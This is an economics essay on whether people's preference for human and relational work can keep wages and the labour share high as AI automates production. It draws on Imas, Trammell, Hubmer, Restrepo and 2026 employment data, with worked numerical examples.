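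The first force is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose a factory worker and a music teacher each earn $20 an hour. New machines let the factory worker produce twice as much in an hour, and the factory raises pay to $40. The teacher still gives one lesson an hour, so the music school has to roughly double both the teacher's pay and its prices to keep the teacher from leaving for the factory. Lessons become more expensive relative to factory goods even though the lessons haven't changed.

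A factory run by AI may not need workers, so it might never bid up teachers' pay. Lessons would still become more expensive relative to the factory's goods if those goods got cheaper.

A higher relative price doesn't always raise the share of spending that goes to lessons, because people may buy fewer of them. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which applies the idea to public services, finds that the share rises only if the quantity of services, relative to other consumption, falls by proportionally less than their relative cost rises. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how readily buyers switch from one product to another. If the relative price of services doubles, spending on services relative to goods is multiplied by 2^(1−*σ*). If *σ* is 0.5, the quantity of services people buy relative to goods falls by 29%, but relative spending rises by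 41%. If *σ* is 2, the relative quantity falls by 75% and relative spending halves.

The second force is the income effect. When machines make goods cheaper, the same wage buys more, so real incomes rise. If preferences are nonhomothetic, people then divide their budgets differently, spending a larger share on products with an income elasticity above one. Spending on these products rises by more than 10% when income rises by 10%.

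To see both forces at work, suppose a household has an income of 100 and must buy 40 units of machine-made goods at a price of 1 each. It splits the rest of its income equally between more goods and human services, which also cost 1 each. The necessary goods leave it with 60, so it spends 30 on services. If the price of goods halves, the necessary goods cost 20, leaving 80, and the household spends 40 on services.

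Repricing what the household bought before the price fell separates the two forces. Those 70 units of goods and 30 of services now cost 65. If the household had only 65 to spend, the price effect would cut its services from 30 units to 22.5, even as their share of its spending rose from 30% to 35%. The household actually has another 35 to spend, and it spends half of that on services. This income effect raises services to 40 units.

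In this example, the price effect alone would raise human services' share of spending but reduce the amount of human work the household buys. The household buys more human work only because it has become richer.

### What past growth shows

*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) estimated the size of the two forces using data on 39 countries since the Second World War and household surveys from the United States and India. According to the paper's 2020 version, when the average American household increases its total spending by 10%, it spends 3.7% more on agricultural products, 8.3% more on manufactured goods and 12% more on services.

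Their model predicts employment in services relative to manufacturing from relative prices, real income and a constant for each country. Imas reports that, on their estimates, income effects account for over 75% of structural change. The 2020 version of their paper gives 73% for the move from manufacturing to services and 98% for changes in agriculture relative to manufacturing.

These are shares of the change that the model predicts within countries, not of all the change that happened. The model explained about 29% of the variation over time in sectors' shares of employment, compared with 13% and 14% for two rival models, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Comin and colleagues also note that the economist Timo Boppart, using different assumptions about how buyers respond to prices, found that price and income effects contributed about equally in the United States.

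Sen (2024), in *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level*, questions whether an income effect is needed to explain the shift in American consumption toward services. People bought relatively more services even as services became more expensive relative to goods. A price effect alone can't explain this if services are treated as a single group, which is one reason to think that rising incomes were responsible. But Sen finds that services with fast productivity growth accounted for the growth in quantity, while those with slow productivity growth accounted for the rise in price. A model that separates the two groups reproduces the shift without an income effect.

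If Sen is right, the slow-growing services, which probably include most teaching and care, took a larger share of spending mainly because they became more expensive. That would make history a weaker guide to what people will want when they are richer.

In countries that are already rich, rising incomes may also do little to shift spending toward services as a whole. Comin and colleagues estimate that in 2000, a 10% rise in total spending would have raised spending on services by 12.9% in Tanzania but by only 10.4% in the Netherlands. Once services take up most of a budget, spending on them can't grow much faster than the budget itself, though spending on a small category within services, such as live music, still could.

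Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measures labour instead of services, which is closer to measuring human work. In the 2018 version, Hubmer linked American household spending to about 400 industries and calculated the share of each product's price that went to workers, including those at suppliers. Between 1980 and 2015, richer households consistently spent a larger share of their money on labour-intensive products. If tastes stay the same, growth should therefore raise demand for labour, but Hubmer finds that the substitution of machines for workers has outweighed this effect since the early 1980s.

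### Imas's case for the relational sector

Imas applies the same reasoning to AI. Machines make standard products cheaper, which raises real incomes. If people want more relational goods and services as they get richer, spending shifts toward the relational sector. Baumol's cost disease adds to the shift if relational work is harder to automate. But Imas points out that this income effect would occur even if machines improved equally fast in every sector.

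The argument depends on relational products having a high income elasticity. Imas expects this because people compare themselves with others. A family can have enough bread, but if people want what others can't have, as the exclusivity experiments suggest, no level of income satisfies everyone. Imas accepts that other things, such as the time people have to enjoy what they buy, could still limit demand.

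His evidence on spending comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2022. The highest-income fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-income fifth. The ratio was much larger for categories such as eating out, entertainment and education. If rich households spent six times as much as poor ones on eating out, for example, the share of their budget going to eating out would be about 40% larger.

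That pattern fits Imas's argument, but the categories are broad. Entertainment can include televisions as well as concerts, and a busy lawyer may eat out to avoid cooking. The survey also compares different households in the same year, so it doesn't show what the poorer ones would buy if their incomes rose.

Imas argues that in rich countries, spending and jobs will move toward the relational sector, and that this will keep labour a substantial part of the economy, though he accepts that workers' share of national income may shrink. Trammell objects that people will also invent new machine-made things to buy. Imas is less hopeful about developing countries, many of which rely on income from making standard products for rich ones.

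Many traditional crafts declined over two centuries in which incomes rose, which seems to be evidence against Imas's view. Imas replies that most households were still poor enough to prefer a machine-made shirt at a tiny fraction of the price. People may go back to buying human work once such goods take up little of their budget, but this should already be happening to some extent in rich countries. Instead, the United States has fewer waiters and musicians per head than it did 15 or 20 years ago, despite being richer.

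### Who receives the gains?

The household in the example bought more services because its income stayed at 100 while goods became cheaper. If AI also cuts its income to 70, it has 50 left after buying the necessary goods and spends 25 of that on services, less than the original 30. It needs an income of 80 to keep spending 30. Even if machines made goods free, it would need 60.

The lost income may go to someone else who buys services. Suppose a worker's household and a machine owner's household both buy services, and AI moves 30 units of income from the worker to the owner.

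| | Worker's spending on services | Owner's spending on services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: goods cost 1, both have 100 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Goods cost 0.5, both still have 100 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 30 moves to the owner, who spends half of it on services | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| 30 moves to the owner, who spends a tenth of it on services | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| 30 moves to the owner, who spends none of it on services | 25 | 40 | 65 |

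Inequality by itself doesn't reduce total spending on human services here. If the owner spends extra income the way the worker would, the total is the same as when both have 100, though the worker gets less service. But if the owner spends none of the extra income on services and AI moves more than 40, rather than 30, the total falls below the original 60.

Some evidence suggests that the very rich spend differently from other people. *The Innovation Engel Curve* (Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2026) studied transactions by 604,499 American households from 2015 to 2019. It counted a firm as a luxury firm if more than half its sales went to the 1% of households that spent the most. Those households spent 30% of their money at luxury firms, while everyone else spent less than 1%.

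The gap exists partly because a firm counted as a luxury firm only if it sold mainly to the top 1%. When the researchers instead used a published list of 100 luxury companies, the share was about 0.15% for most households and reached only about 1% at the very top. They also have no direct evidence that luxuries involve more human work. In their model, "artisans" make exclusive goods using labour alone by assumption, but some luxuries, such as yachts, also need a lot of machinery.

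Growth in average income may have done more than rising inequality to move spending toward human work. Hubmer finds that rising average income increased demand for labour-intensive products at least ten times as much as growing inequality in household spending did. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds a larger role for inequality. It estimates how much changes in household incomes between 1980 and 2016 raised demand for both high-skilled and low-skilled work, and attributes a quarter of that effect to rising income inequality.

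Most working households relied on wages throughout these periods. If AI moved most income from wages to profits, the distribution of income could change far more than it ever did in the data, and the spending habits of a few owners would matter much more.

### Could demand collapse?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers an extreme case in which owners don't want to buy more of anything. A hundred workers and ten owners live on an island and eat fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each per day. When machines replace the fishermen, the workers can still harvest coconuts. When machines also replace the coconut harvesters, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners together buy 200 items a day, so most of the machines' capacity to produce 10,000 goes unused.

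Imas then turns the story into a model in which demand determines output. Baseline spending doesn't depend on income. Beyond that, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. Output equals baseline spending divided by the share of an extra dollar that people don't spend.

If 60% of income goes to workers, people spend 62 cents of an average extra dollar. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38, or 100. Suppose AI cuts workers' share to 5%, and cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. People now spend 23.5 cents of an average extra dollar, and output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could make more than before.

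Imas thinks this is unlikely, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way. How far depends on how much baseline spending rises. If it rises only to 40, output falls once the labour share drops below about 57%. If it rises to 60, the threshold is about 29%.

The assumption that nobody invests what the owners save is less plausible. Imas also tries a version with investment, in which output can still fall if interest rates can't go low enough. In that example, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a fall. But AI might create plenty of profitable investments. In his podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that it would be strange for owners of very capable AI to stop wanting more data centres.

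Imas also expects that governments would respond before the economy shrank, for example by giving everyone a share in a public investment fund. In the household example, a dividend of 30 would restore the lost income and raise spending on services from 25 back to 40.

His essay on scarcity adds another reply. Owners who want what others can't have can keep spending on relational goods after they have enough of everything else. This spending would prevent a collapse and create human work, while investment might only prevent the collapse. If owners put their money into data centres that robots build, output keeps growing but displaced workers earn little from it. In Patel's podcast, Imas describes a possible scenario, not a forecast, in which people come to have enough of what capital provides, so the returns on investment fall and owners consume more.

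Growth in human services doesn't guarantee prosperity either. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues with one service that machines can't provide. As software lasts longer, companies need fewer programmers. Some programmers then move into the service, which pushes down pay there. Young workers save less as a result, which leaves less money for investment. In one simulation, national income first rose by 7.8% and then fell to 4.2% below its starting point, while wages fell by 25%. When people saved a larger share of their income, the same technology left them permanently better off.

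### From services to human contact

The historical evidence is about services and labour, which are not the same as relational work. When Comin and colleagues divided the economy into nine sectors, the most income-elastic was finance, insurance and real estate. Much of this sector involves little human contact. A family that rents a bigger flat, for example, spends more on services but may never meet the landlord.

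Hubmer's measure has a similar problem because it includes pay all along the supply chain. A piece of furniture can be labour-intensive because of the people who cut the wood, drove the lorry and kept the accounts. Few buyers would pay extra to have people do all of those jobs.

Richer people may also buy labour-intensive products because machines can't make them yet. Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, describe an economy in which people move to more sophisticated goods as they get richer. Only people can make these goods at first, but machines can later make them too, and workers move on to newer goods. This process could produce Hubmer's pattern even if no buyer cared who did the work. It would stop creating jobs if AI could make each new product as soon as people wanted it.

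The price effect may also reverse when the comparison is between people and machines instead of services and goods. Comin and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.26 among American households and 0.57 across countries. Because both values are below one, cheaper goods raise the share of spending that goes to services. But an AI tutor is a much closer substitute for a human tutor than a loaf of bread is. If *σ* between the two tutors is above one, a cheaper AI tutor takes spending away from the human. This is probably the case unless the human premium is large enough that buyers see the two kinds of lesson as very different products.

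Imas says on Patel's podcast that there are no data on which jobs are relational. He proposes applying something like the substitution test to one part of a job at a time. A doctor's job could count as relational if patients would pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis, even if machines did the rest of the job.

His prediction also depends on how this premium changes with income. Suppose a household earning $50,000 would pay $10 extra for a lesson from a human tutor, and a household earning $200,000 would pay $30 extra. The richer household earns four times as much but would pay only three times the premium. If families followed this pattern as they got richer and kept buying the same number of lessons, the premium would take up a smaller share of their income, even though they would pay more of it per lesson.

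## Can demand for human work keep wages a large share of income?

In principle, even a mild preference for human work could keep wages a large share of income, or push that share close to 100%, as machines become more productive. Trammell makes this argument in the Forethought essay but still expects the share to fall toward zero, partly because machines will keep producing new things that people want.

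His prediction is about the labour share, which can fall even while wages rise. Trammell takes no position on whether wages will rise.

### How a mild taste could be enough

Trammell imagines an economy with two products, machine output (*K*) and human work (*L*). A typical person's utility, or wellbeing, is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where e is about 2.718. The first part is the benefit from machine output. It approaches 10 as *K* grows but never exceeds it, because people eventually have almost everything machines can give them. The benefit from human work never exceeds 1, so people could do without it and lose little.

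The number of workers per person can't grow much, so we can hold *L* at 1 while *K* rises. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit, because if they weren't, people could do better by buying more of one product and less of the other. One more unit of machine output is worth 10e^(−*K*), and one more unit of human work is worth e^(−1), or about 0.37. Multiplying each value by its quantity gives relative spending.

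| Machine output (*K*) | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine output | Spending on human work | Labour share | Machine output that a unit of human work can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% | 810 |

In this example, the wage and the labour share rise together. Between *K* = 5 and *K* = 10, machine output doubles, but the value of one more unit falls by 99%, so people spend far less on it in total. Spending on a product falls whenever its price drops by more than half as its quantity doubles. Trammell points out that this eventually happens with any product whose total benefit levels off at a fixed limit.

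At *K* = 10, people in this economy spend 99% of their money on human work, although they aren't especially attached to it and get 94% of their utility from machines. Prices depend on what one more unit is worth, which is why water can be cheap even though nobody can live without it.

The labour share falls from 29% at *K* = 0.1 to 9% at *K* = 1 before it begins to climb. If the real economy worked like this, a falling labour share in the early years of automation wouldn't rule out a recovery.

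Human work is also a luxury in this model. When *K* is 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys only machine output, while someone with an average budget spends about half of it on human work. As budgets grow further, the share approaches five sixths.

Standard growth models predict that the labour share falls toward zero once automation is advanced enough. Trammell thinks they underrate the chance that it stays high, partly because most of them have a single product, "output", which people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. In such a model, labour can keep a high share only if making machines also requires people. But a concertgoer who wants a human violinist probably doesn't care who built the robots that built the concert hall. If one robot could build 100 more in a year, as Trammell imagines on Patel's podcast, robots would become very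 cheap compared with performances, because the number of performers would stay the same.

The models also usually assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets the same way, which makes different products easier to add together. That assumption rules out luxuries, so people in these models can't shift their spending toward human work as they get richer.

### What if other things stay scarce?

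Human work does so well in the example because it is the only thing that stays scarce. Trammell points out that natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts and flight paths for private jets may stay scarce too. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation. Neither sector is close to dominating the economy, so their present size gives little reason to expect performers, rather than minerals, to end up with a large share of income.

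Suppose people value beaches exactly as much as human work, and beaches are just as scarce. At *K* = 10, each would account for about half of spending. If there were nine such goods instead of one, the labour share would be only 10%, and the goods' owners would receive nearly all the rest.

Some machine-made products may also keep their value because people use them to compete. If two companies in a lawsuit each double their number of AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but a company that stopped using them would fall behind. When only relative effort matters, doubling the supply halves the price and leaves total spending unchanged. In a war that the larger force always wins, extra weapons might stay just as valuable no matter how many both sides had, and military spending could take a growing share of income. Legal spending might instead shrink if, beyond a certain point, the evidence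 decided the case regardless of what either side spent.

A few people may also have wants that can never be fully satisfied. Trammell gives the example of a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. Such a philanthropist would always have a use for more machines.

### What else could the buyer do with the time?

Enjoying a human service often takes time, and better machines make that time more valuable. Trammell illustrates this with a different formula:

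*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*

Here, *L* is the fraction of time a person spends on human services, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. Spending all their time on machine-made experiences is worth *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)), and spending it all on human services is worth 1. If the first value is larger, the person is better off with no human services.

At *K* = 1, the part in brackets is about 0.63. If *N* is 1.5, time with machines is worth 0.95, so people spend all their time on human services. If *N* rises to 2, time with machines is worth 1.26, so people spend all their time with machines instead. They wouldn't go back even if human services were free, because the services would still take time. Trammell compares this with a slow, bumpy horse, which most people wouldn't use for transport today even if it were free.

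This threatens wages as well as the labour share. Nobody can earn a living from a service that people wouldn't accept for free. Trammell thinks wages could fall to zero for this reason, though a few exceptional musicians might still be paid.

The complete switch happens because the formula makes every hour with a person worth the same. In reality, the first hour may be worth much more than the tenth. If the last term were 2√*L* instead of *L*, people would spend a quarter of their time on human services when time with machines is worth 2, and 1% when it is worth 10. That share would keep falling as time with machines became more valuable, but it would never reach zero.

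This objection also applies to some kinds of work more than others. A song can take years to write and four minutes to hear, so a listener can enjoy a lot of human work in little time. A handmade jumper takes up none of its wearer's time, though Trammell notes that it takes up space that a more comfortable or beautiful one could use. And if a robot takes as long as a nurse to wash a patient, choosing the robot saves no time, so the objection is weaker for care that people need anyway than for entertainment.

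### Will new products keep arriving?

Trammell also uses the soft drinks market to show how new products can stop a scarce one from taking a growing share of spending. If the only drinks were Coke and 7Up, and companies made ever more 7Up but no more Coke, people would eventually tire of 7Up and Coke's share of spending would rise. But companies invented other drinks. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, even though its maker can limit supply to maximise profit. Workers are in a weaker position because they don't all belong to one union that sets the supply of labour.

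Across whole economies, new goods have absorbed spending that might otherwise have gone to human performers. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend all their extra money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of it, because people also want cars and smartphones.

To include new products in the model, Trammell changes the first part of the original formula to *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)). *N* is now the most utility machines could provide with the products invented so far. The table again holds human work at 1.

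| Machine output (*K*) | Labour share if *N* stays at 10 | Labour share if *N* grows as fast as *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

The middle column gives the same results as the original example, with machine output measured in smaller units. In the right-hand column, the wage for a unit of human work always buys one unit of machine output, so wages don't fall, and workers gain a little from having more products to choose from. Their share of income falls because total income grows much faster than their pay.

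This result depends on invention keeping up with production. If machine output rose from 10 to 1,000 but *N* rose only from 10 to 100, the labour share would be 89%. Trammell thinks invention will probably keep up, because AI can both invent and manufacture products, and the range of possible products is almost unlimited. People can invent new kinds of performance too, but only within the limits of what a human can do.

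Trammell allows for exceptions. Even an enormous investment in machine entertainment might not produce anything people would rather watch than Lionel Messi playing football or Magnus Carlsen playing chess. But if only a few stars kept their audiences, everyone else's wages could still shrink to a tiny share of income.

### Status without hiring anyone

Rich people might spend heavily on human work to show their status. Trammell replies that they can also gain status by owning things that make money, such as sports teams, media companies and rocket companies, or by being richer than everyone else. Once machines can build machines, people can compete for status in these ways without employing anyone.

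Over time, people who compete through investment will also own more of the wealth. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes. One reinvests almost everything and grows 10% richer each year, while the other spends more and grows 5% richer. After 50 years, the first owns 91% of their combined wealth, so that person's tastes largely determine what the economy produces.

On Patel's podcast, Imas objects that tycoons have usually wanted admiration and spent their money on things like libraries. Trammell answers that such fortunes didn't take over the economy because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. That might change if rich people lived much longer. Imas accepts that the argument works for people who want wealth for its own sake, but thinks few people do. The argument might still hold with only a few such people if wealth became concentrated enough.

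### What has happened to the labour share so far?

Hubmer's work on the United States gives some support to both sides. Until the early 1980s, richer households' taste for labour-intensive products roughly offset the replacement of workers by machines, and the labour share was fairly stable. Since then, the replacement of workers has had the larger effect.

According to Hubmer's 2018 version, the price of equipment and software relative to consumer products fell by about 3% a year before 1982 and about 6% a year afterwards. Companies responded by using more machines in place of workers. The model produces a 5.3% fall in the labour share, or 3.7% in a version that also matches data on investment.

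Trammell thinks new inventions explain much of this, because they gave people more uses for machines. But Hubmer's model has a fixed list of products and doesn't track new varieties within each one, so its results show that technology outweighed people's tastes, but not how much of the effect came from new products.

Economists also disagree about whether the labour share has fallen. Imas says on Patel's podcast that one paper finds no fall when the accounting rules are kept the same over time. The paper is probably Atkeson's *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share* (2020).

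A larger problem for Trammell's argument is that labour's share of income didn't collapse over centuries of new products, even if singers lost out as spending moved to cars and smartphones. Patel puts the share at roughly 60% for hundreds of years.

Trammell answers that the new products needed workers too. In the American computer and electronics industry, only about half of the value added along the whole supply chain goes to capital, and that share has been very stable. The rest goes to people, including those who make the machines that make the computers. Struck and Velic give a related explanation, that labour keeps a large share because the high-quality machines needed to automate more sophisticated products remain scarce. Neither explanation gives a reason for labour to keep its share if machines could make every new product, and every machine needed to produce it, without human help,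 so the historical record is less reassuring about that case.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) questions whether the labour share could reach zero. The article responds to an earlier essay by Trammell and Patel, so it doesn't discuss the taste for human work. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, perhaps to 60% or 70%, but argues that 100% would require much stronger assumptions. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or people would have to keep accumulating machines forever.

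Machines can accumulate endlessly only if investors keep earning enough to make saving worthwhile, however many machines already exist. Albrecht suggests that savers want a return of 3–5% a year after depreciation, the value their machines lose. Rapid progress increases depreciation because new AI systems make old ones obsolete. If a machine lost 30% of its value each year and savers wanted 4%, it would have to earn 34% a year.

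This argument assumes that a dollar of savings always buys the same amount of machinery, but Trammell expects machines to get much cheaper relative to consumer products. Albrecht accepts that cheaper machines would be easier to keep accumulating, and says most studies find that companies can't easily replace workers with machines. However, Hubmer finds more replacement when counting whole supply chains.

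Albrecht gives good reasons to doubt that the labour share will fall to exactly zero. But Trammell says that a share below 5% would have much the same consequences for inequality and power as a share of zero, so ruling that out is only mildly reassuring.

### Where Imas and Trammell disagree

Imas expects the labour share to remain substantial even if it falls, and thinks Trammell focuses too much on performers. Teaching, care, therapy and hospitality employ far more people, and the human part of those jobs may become more important as machines take over the paperwork.

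Imas also notes that billionaires can afford any machine-made product, yet spend a lot of time and money on handmade clothes, art by particular artists and food prepared by hand. Other people might do the same if they became that rich.

Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that rich people have probably bought more human work than poor people since the Dark Ages. Incomes have since risen hundreds of times over, but people still spend almost nothing on performers. Studying today's billionaires may therefore be as misleading as predicting the budget of an American who earns $40,000 in 2026 from that of a rich person in medieval England, who had far fewer other things to buy.

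Imas answers that today's billionaires are choosing between handmade goods and cheap, automated alternatives, a choice medieval buyers didn't have. This makes billionaires' spending somewhat better evidence about a highly automated economy. But billionaires can't buy products that nobody has invented yet, so their spending can't show whether those products would draw money away from human work.

Imas's point about the size of the category is stronger, because spending on performers leaves out work such as nursing. But counting a nurse's whole salary would overstate the category. Suppose jobs in teaching, care and similar services paid 20% of national income, and buyers wanted a person for only a quarter of the work. If machines did the rest, and total spending and pay rates stayed the same, these jobs would pay 5% of national income. That share would then rise or fall depending on whether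 demand for the human part grew faster or slower than the rest of the economy.

### Good wages with a tiny share, or no living wage at all

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) describes an economy in which workers keep earning money while their share of income falls to zero. In this economy, AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. It takes over all the work essential for growth, which Restrepo calls bottleneck work, but some less essential (supplementary) work may still go only to humans.

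In this economy, wages depend on how much computing power it would take to replace a worker. Suppose replacing a worker takes one unit, and each unit produces $50,000 a year. If the economy has one unit per worker, workers earn $50,000 each and receive half of all income. If it has 99 units per worker, they still earn $50,000 each but receive only 1% of income. Fortune (2026) describes this as a break in the link between wages and economic growth.

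Wages could still end up higher than today's. When Empiricrafting, an economics newsletter and podcast, discussed the paper, one host gave a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after such AI arrives. The hosts also thought human work would probably keep the labour share above zero for centuries, partly because social constraints would reserve some work for people.

Restrepo's result doesn't refute the optimistic version of Trammell's model, because it starts from different assumptions. If a concert has to have human performers, no amount of computing power can replace them. In the slides for Restrepo's paper, the model can describe utility as well as output, but it assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles the total. People therefore never get close to having enough, whereas the labour share rises in Trammell's example because they do.

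If buyers in the $50,000 example paid a human premium of $20,000 a year for each worker, wages would rise by 40%, to $70,000. But with 99 units of computing power per worker, the labour share would rise only from 1% to 1.4%. To keep the labour share high, the premium would have to grow roughly as fast as the economy.

Korinek and Juelfs are more concerned about whether people can live on their wages. They accept that nostalgic jobs could keep pay above subsistence, but only if there were enough of them. Work can be essential and still pay very little. In their example, an economy needs one person to switch on the machines each morning, and additional workers produce less than they need to live on. When everyone competes for the job, the wage falls below subsistence.

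The same could happen to work that buyers want a person to do. Suppose buyers spend a fixed $100 million a year on nostalgic jobs. If 2,000 people do them, each earns $50,000. If 200,000 people have no other work and share the same money, each earns $500, which is half the $1,000 that Korinek and Juelfs use as an example of the cost of subsistence. The labour share is the same in both cases. Korinek and Juelfs point out that more generous benefits could raise wages because fewer people would look for work. If half of the 200,000 stopped competing for these jobs, the others would earn $1,000 each, and the labour share would still be the same.

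## How far does relational work slow the loss of jobs?

Relational work could slow the loss of jobs in two ways. Employers may cut relational jobs more slowly than others, and relational businesses may hire people who lose their jobs elsewhere. So far, American jobs in health and social care have grown while many of the jobs most exposed to AI have shrunk. But an ageing population could explain much of that growth even if no patient cared who or what treated them. The sectors Imas has in mind might hire 10 million displaced workers over 20 years, but probably not over five.

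The size of these sectors limits how much slower cuts can help. Imas puts them at nearly 50 million jobs. A broader count covering health care, social assistance, education, leisure and hospitality, and personal and laundry services comes to 57.5 million, or 36% of American payroll jobs. It uses figures from *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' jobs report for October.

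If AI eliminated 3% of all other jobs in a year and none of these 57.5 million, total employment would fall by 1.9% instead of 3%. But the 57.5 million include hospital accountants and hotel cleaners. If customers wanted a person for only a quarter of the work in these jobs, and the rest disappeared at the same 3% rate as work elsewhere, total employment would fall by 2.7%.

### Which sectors are growing?

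The table compares jobs in these sectors with jobs in four industries where AI can do many of the tasks.

| | Jobs in October 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 18.6 million | +2.1% |
| Social assistance, including child care | 5.4 million | +2.7% |
| Education, public and private | 14.9 million | −0.2% |
| Leisure and hospitality | 17.0 million | +0.1% |
| Personal and laundry services | 1.6 million | +1.6% |
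| Information, such as publishing and telecoms | 2.7 million | −4.2% |
| Finance and insurance | 6.6 million | −1.4% |
| Computer systems design | 2.4 million | −1.1% |
| Legal services | 1.3 million | +1.9% |
| All payroll jobs | 159.3 million | +0.6% |

These figures are preliminary. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions have since removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October totals, which would cut the overall growth rate to about 0.5%.

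The five relational sectors gained about 525,000 jobs, and health care and social assistance accounted for 519,000 of them. Education and hospitality barely changed. Job growth has slowed even in health care, which gained an average of 39,000 jobs a month in the year before November 2025, according to an earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics report, but 31,000 a month in the year before October 2026.

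Pay growth gives no sign that employers are competing hard for carers and teachers. Average hourly pay rose by 2.0% in private education and health services, compared with 3.1% across the private sector and 4.6% in information, which was losing jobs. But averages also depend on who is working. Jobs in home health care, which pays poorly, grew by 4.4%, which pulls down the sector's average. Similarly, average pay in information can rise when software companies stop hiring junior staff, even if nobody's pay goes up.

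### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on hiring since 2022 comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month and sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed group.

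Young workers fared much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of losing more of the ones they had, and the gap was clearer in employment than in base pay.

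AI may not have caused all of this. The gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9 once the researchers account for how many workers in each occupation went to college. More and less exposed occupations were also on different trends before ChatGPT's release, especially during the pandemic.

Findings from other places and periods differ. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues find in *Across the Atlantic* that large companies in the United States and the European Union cut early-career employment after 2022, with larger cuts in more exposed work. But they also cite Finnish research that found little difference in jobs or pay between more and less exposed occupations in the first two years after ChatGPT. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) find in *Rethinking Automation Risk* that American occupations well suited to AI gained jobs and pay between 2019 and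 2024, though most of that period came before ChatGPT.

The ADP study provides little evidence about relational work in particular. It sorts jobs by what AI can do, so its less exposed groups mix carers with people who do physical work for customers they never meet. It also includes relatively few restaurant and hotel workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that its estimates differ from those based on government surveys mainly in education, health care and public administration. Education and health care employ most of the carers and teachers in Imas's relational sector.

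### Would care have grown anyway?

Care could grow this fast without any human premium. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the growth it expects in health and social care to an ageing population and more chronic illness. An 85-year-old who can't get dressed alone needs help whether they would prefer a person or a robot, and no robot can yet do a home carer's whole job.

Governments also pay for much of this work. State and local governments employ 73% of workers in American education, and Medicare and Medicaid pay for a large share of care for older and poorer people. Employment therefore depends on public budgets as well as what patients and parents want.

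A preference for human workers can keep a job from being automated, but the job still depends on demand for the service. If the preference were driving employment, the jobs that people most want to keep human should be among those doing best. Childcare workers ranked second in Friis and Riley's survey of jobs that people don't want automated, but child care services lost 1.1% of their jobs over the year. Performing arts and spectator sports lost 2.0%. Few parents probably replaced a nursery with a machine. They may have had fewer children or been unable to afford the fees.

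Medical secretaries are an example of the same thing in a job that AI can do. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports on 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI. Their total employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while employment across the economy rose by 0.8%. Yet employment of medical secretaries, one of the 18, grew fast. Few patients would pay extra for a person to book their appointments, so the more likely reason is that there were more appointments to book.

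Customer service representatives led the losses, even though they talk to people all day, probably because most callers only want their problem solved.

A fair test of the human premium would compare jobs that AI can do equally well and that have similar growth in demand, but whose customers differ in how much they care that a person does the work.

### Tasks that are hard to separate

Some jobs may last because employers can't easily split them up. In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that one person has to do together.

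Radiologists are the usual example of workers whom AI was expected to replace but hasn't. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* notes that ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but hospitals are short of radiologists. Population ageing has increased the number of scans, and besides reading them, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, explain the results and sign the reports.

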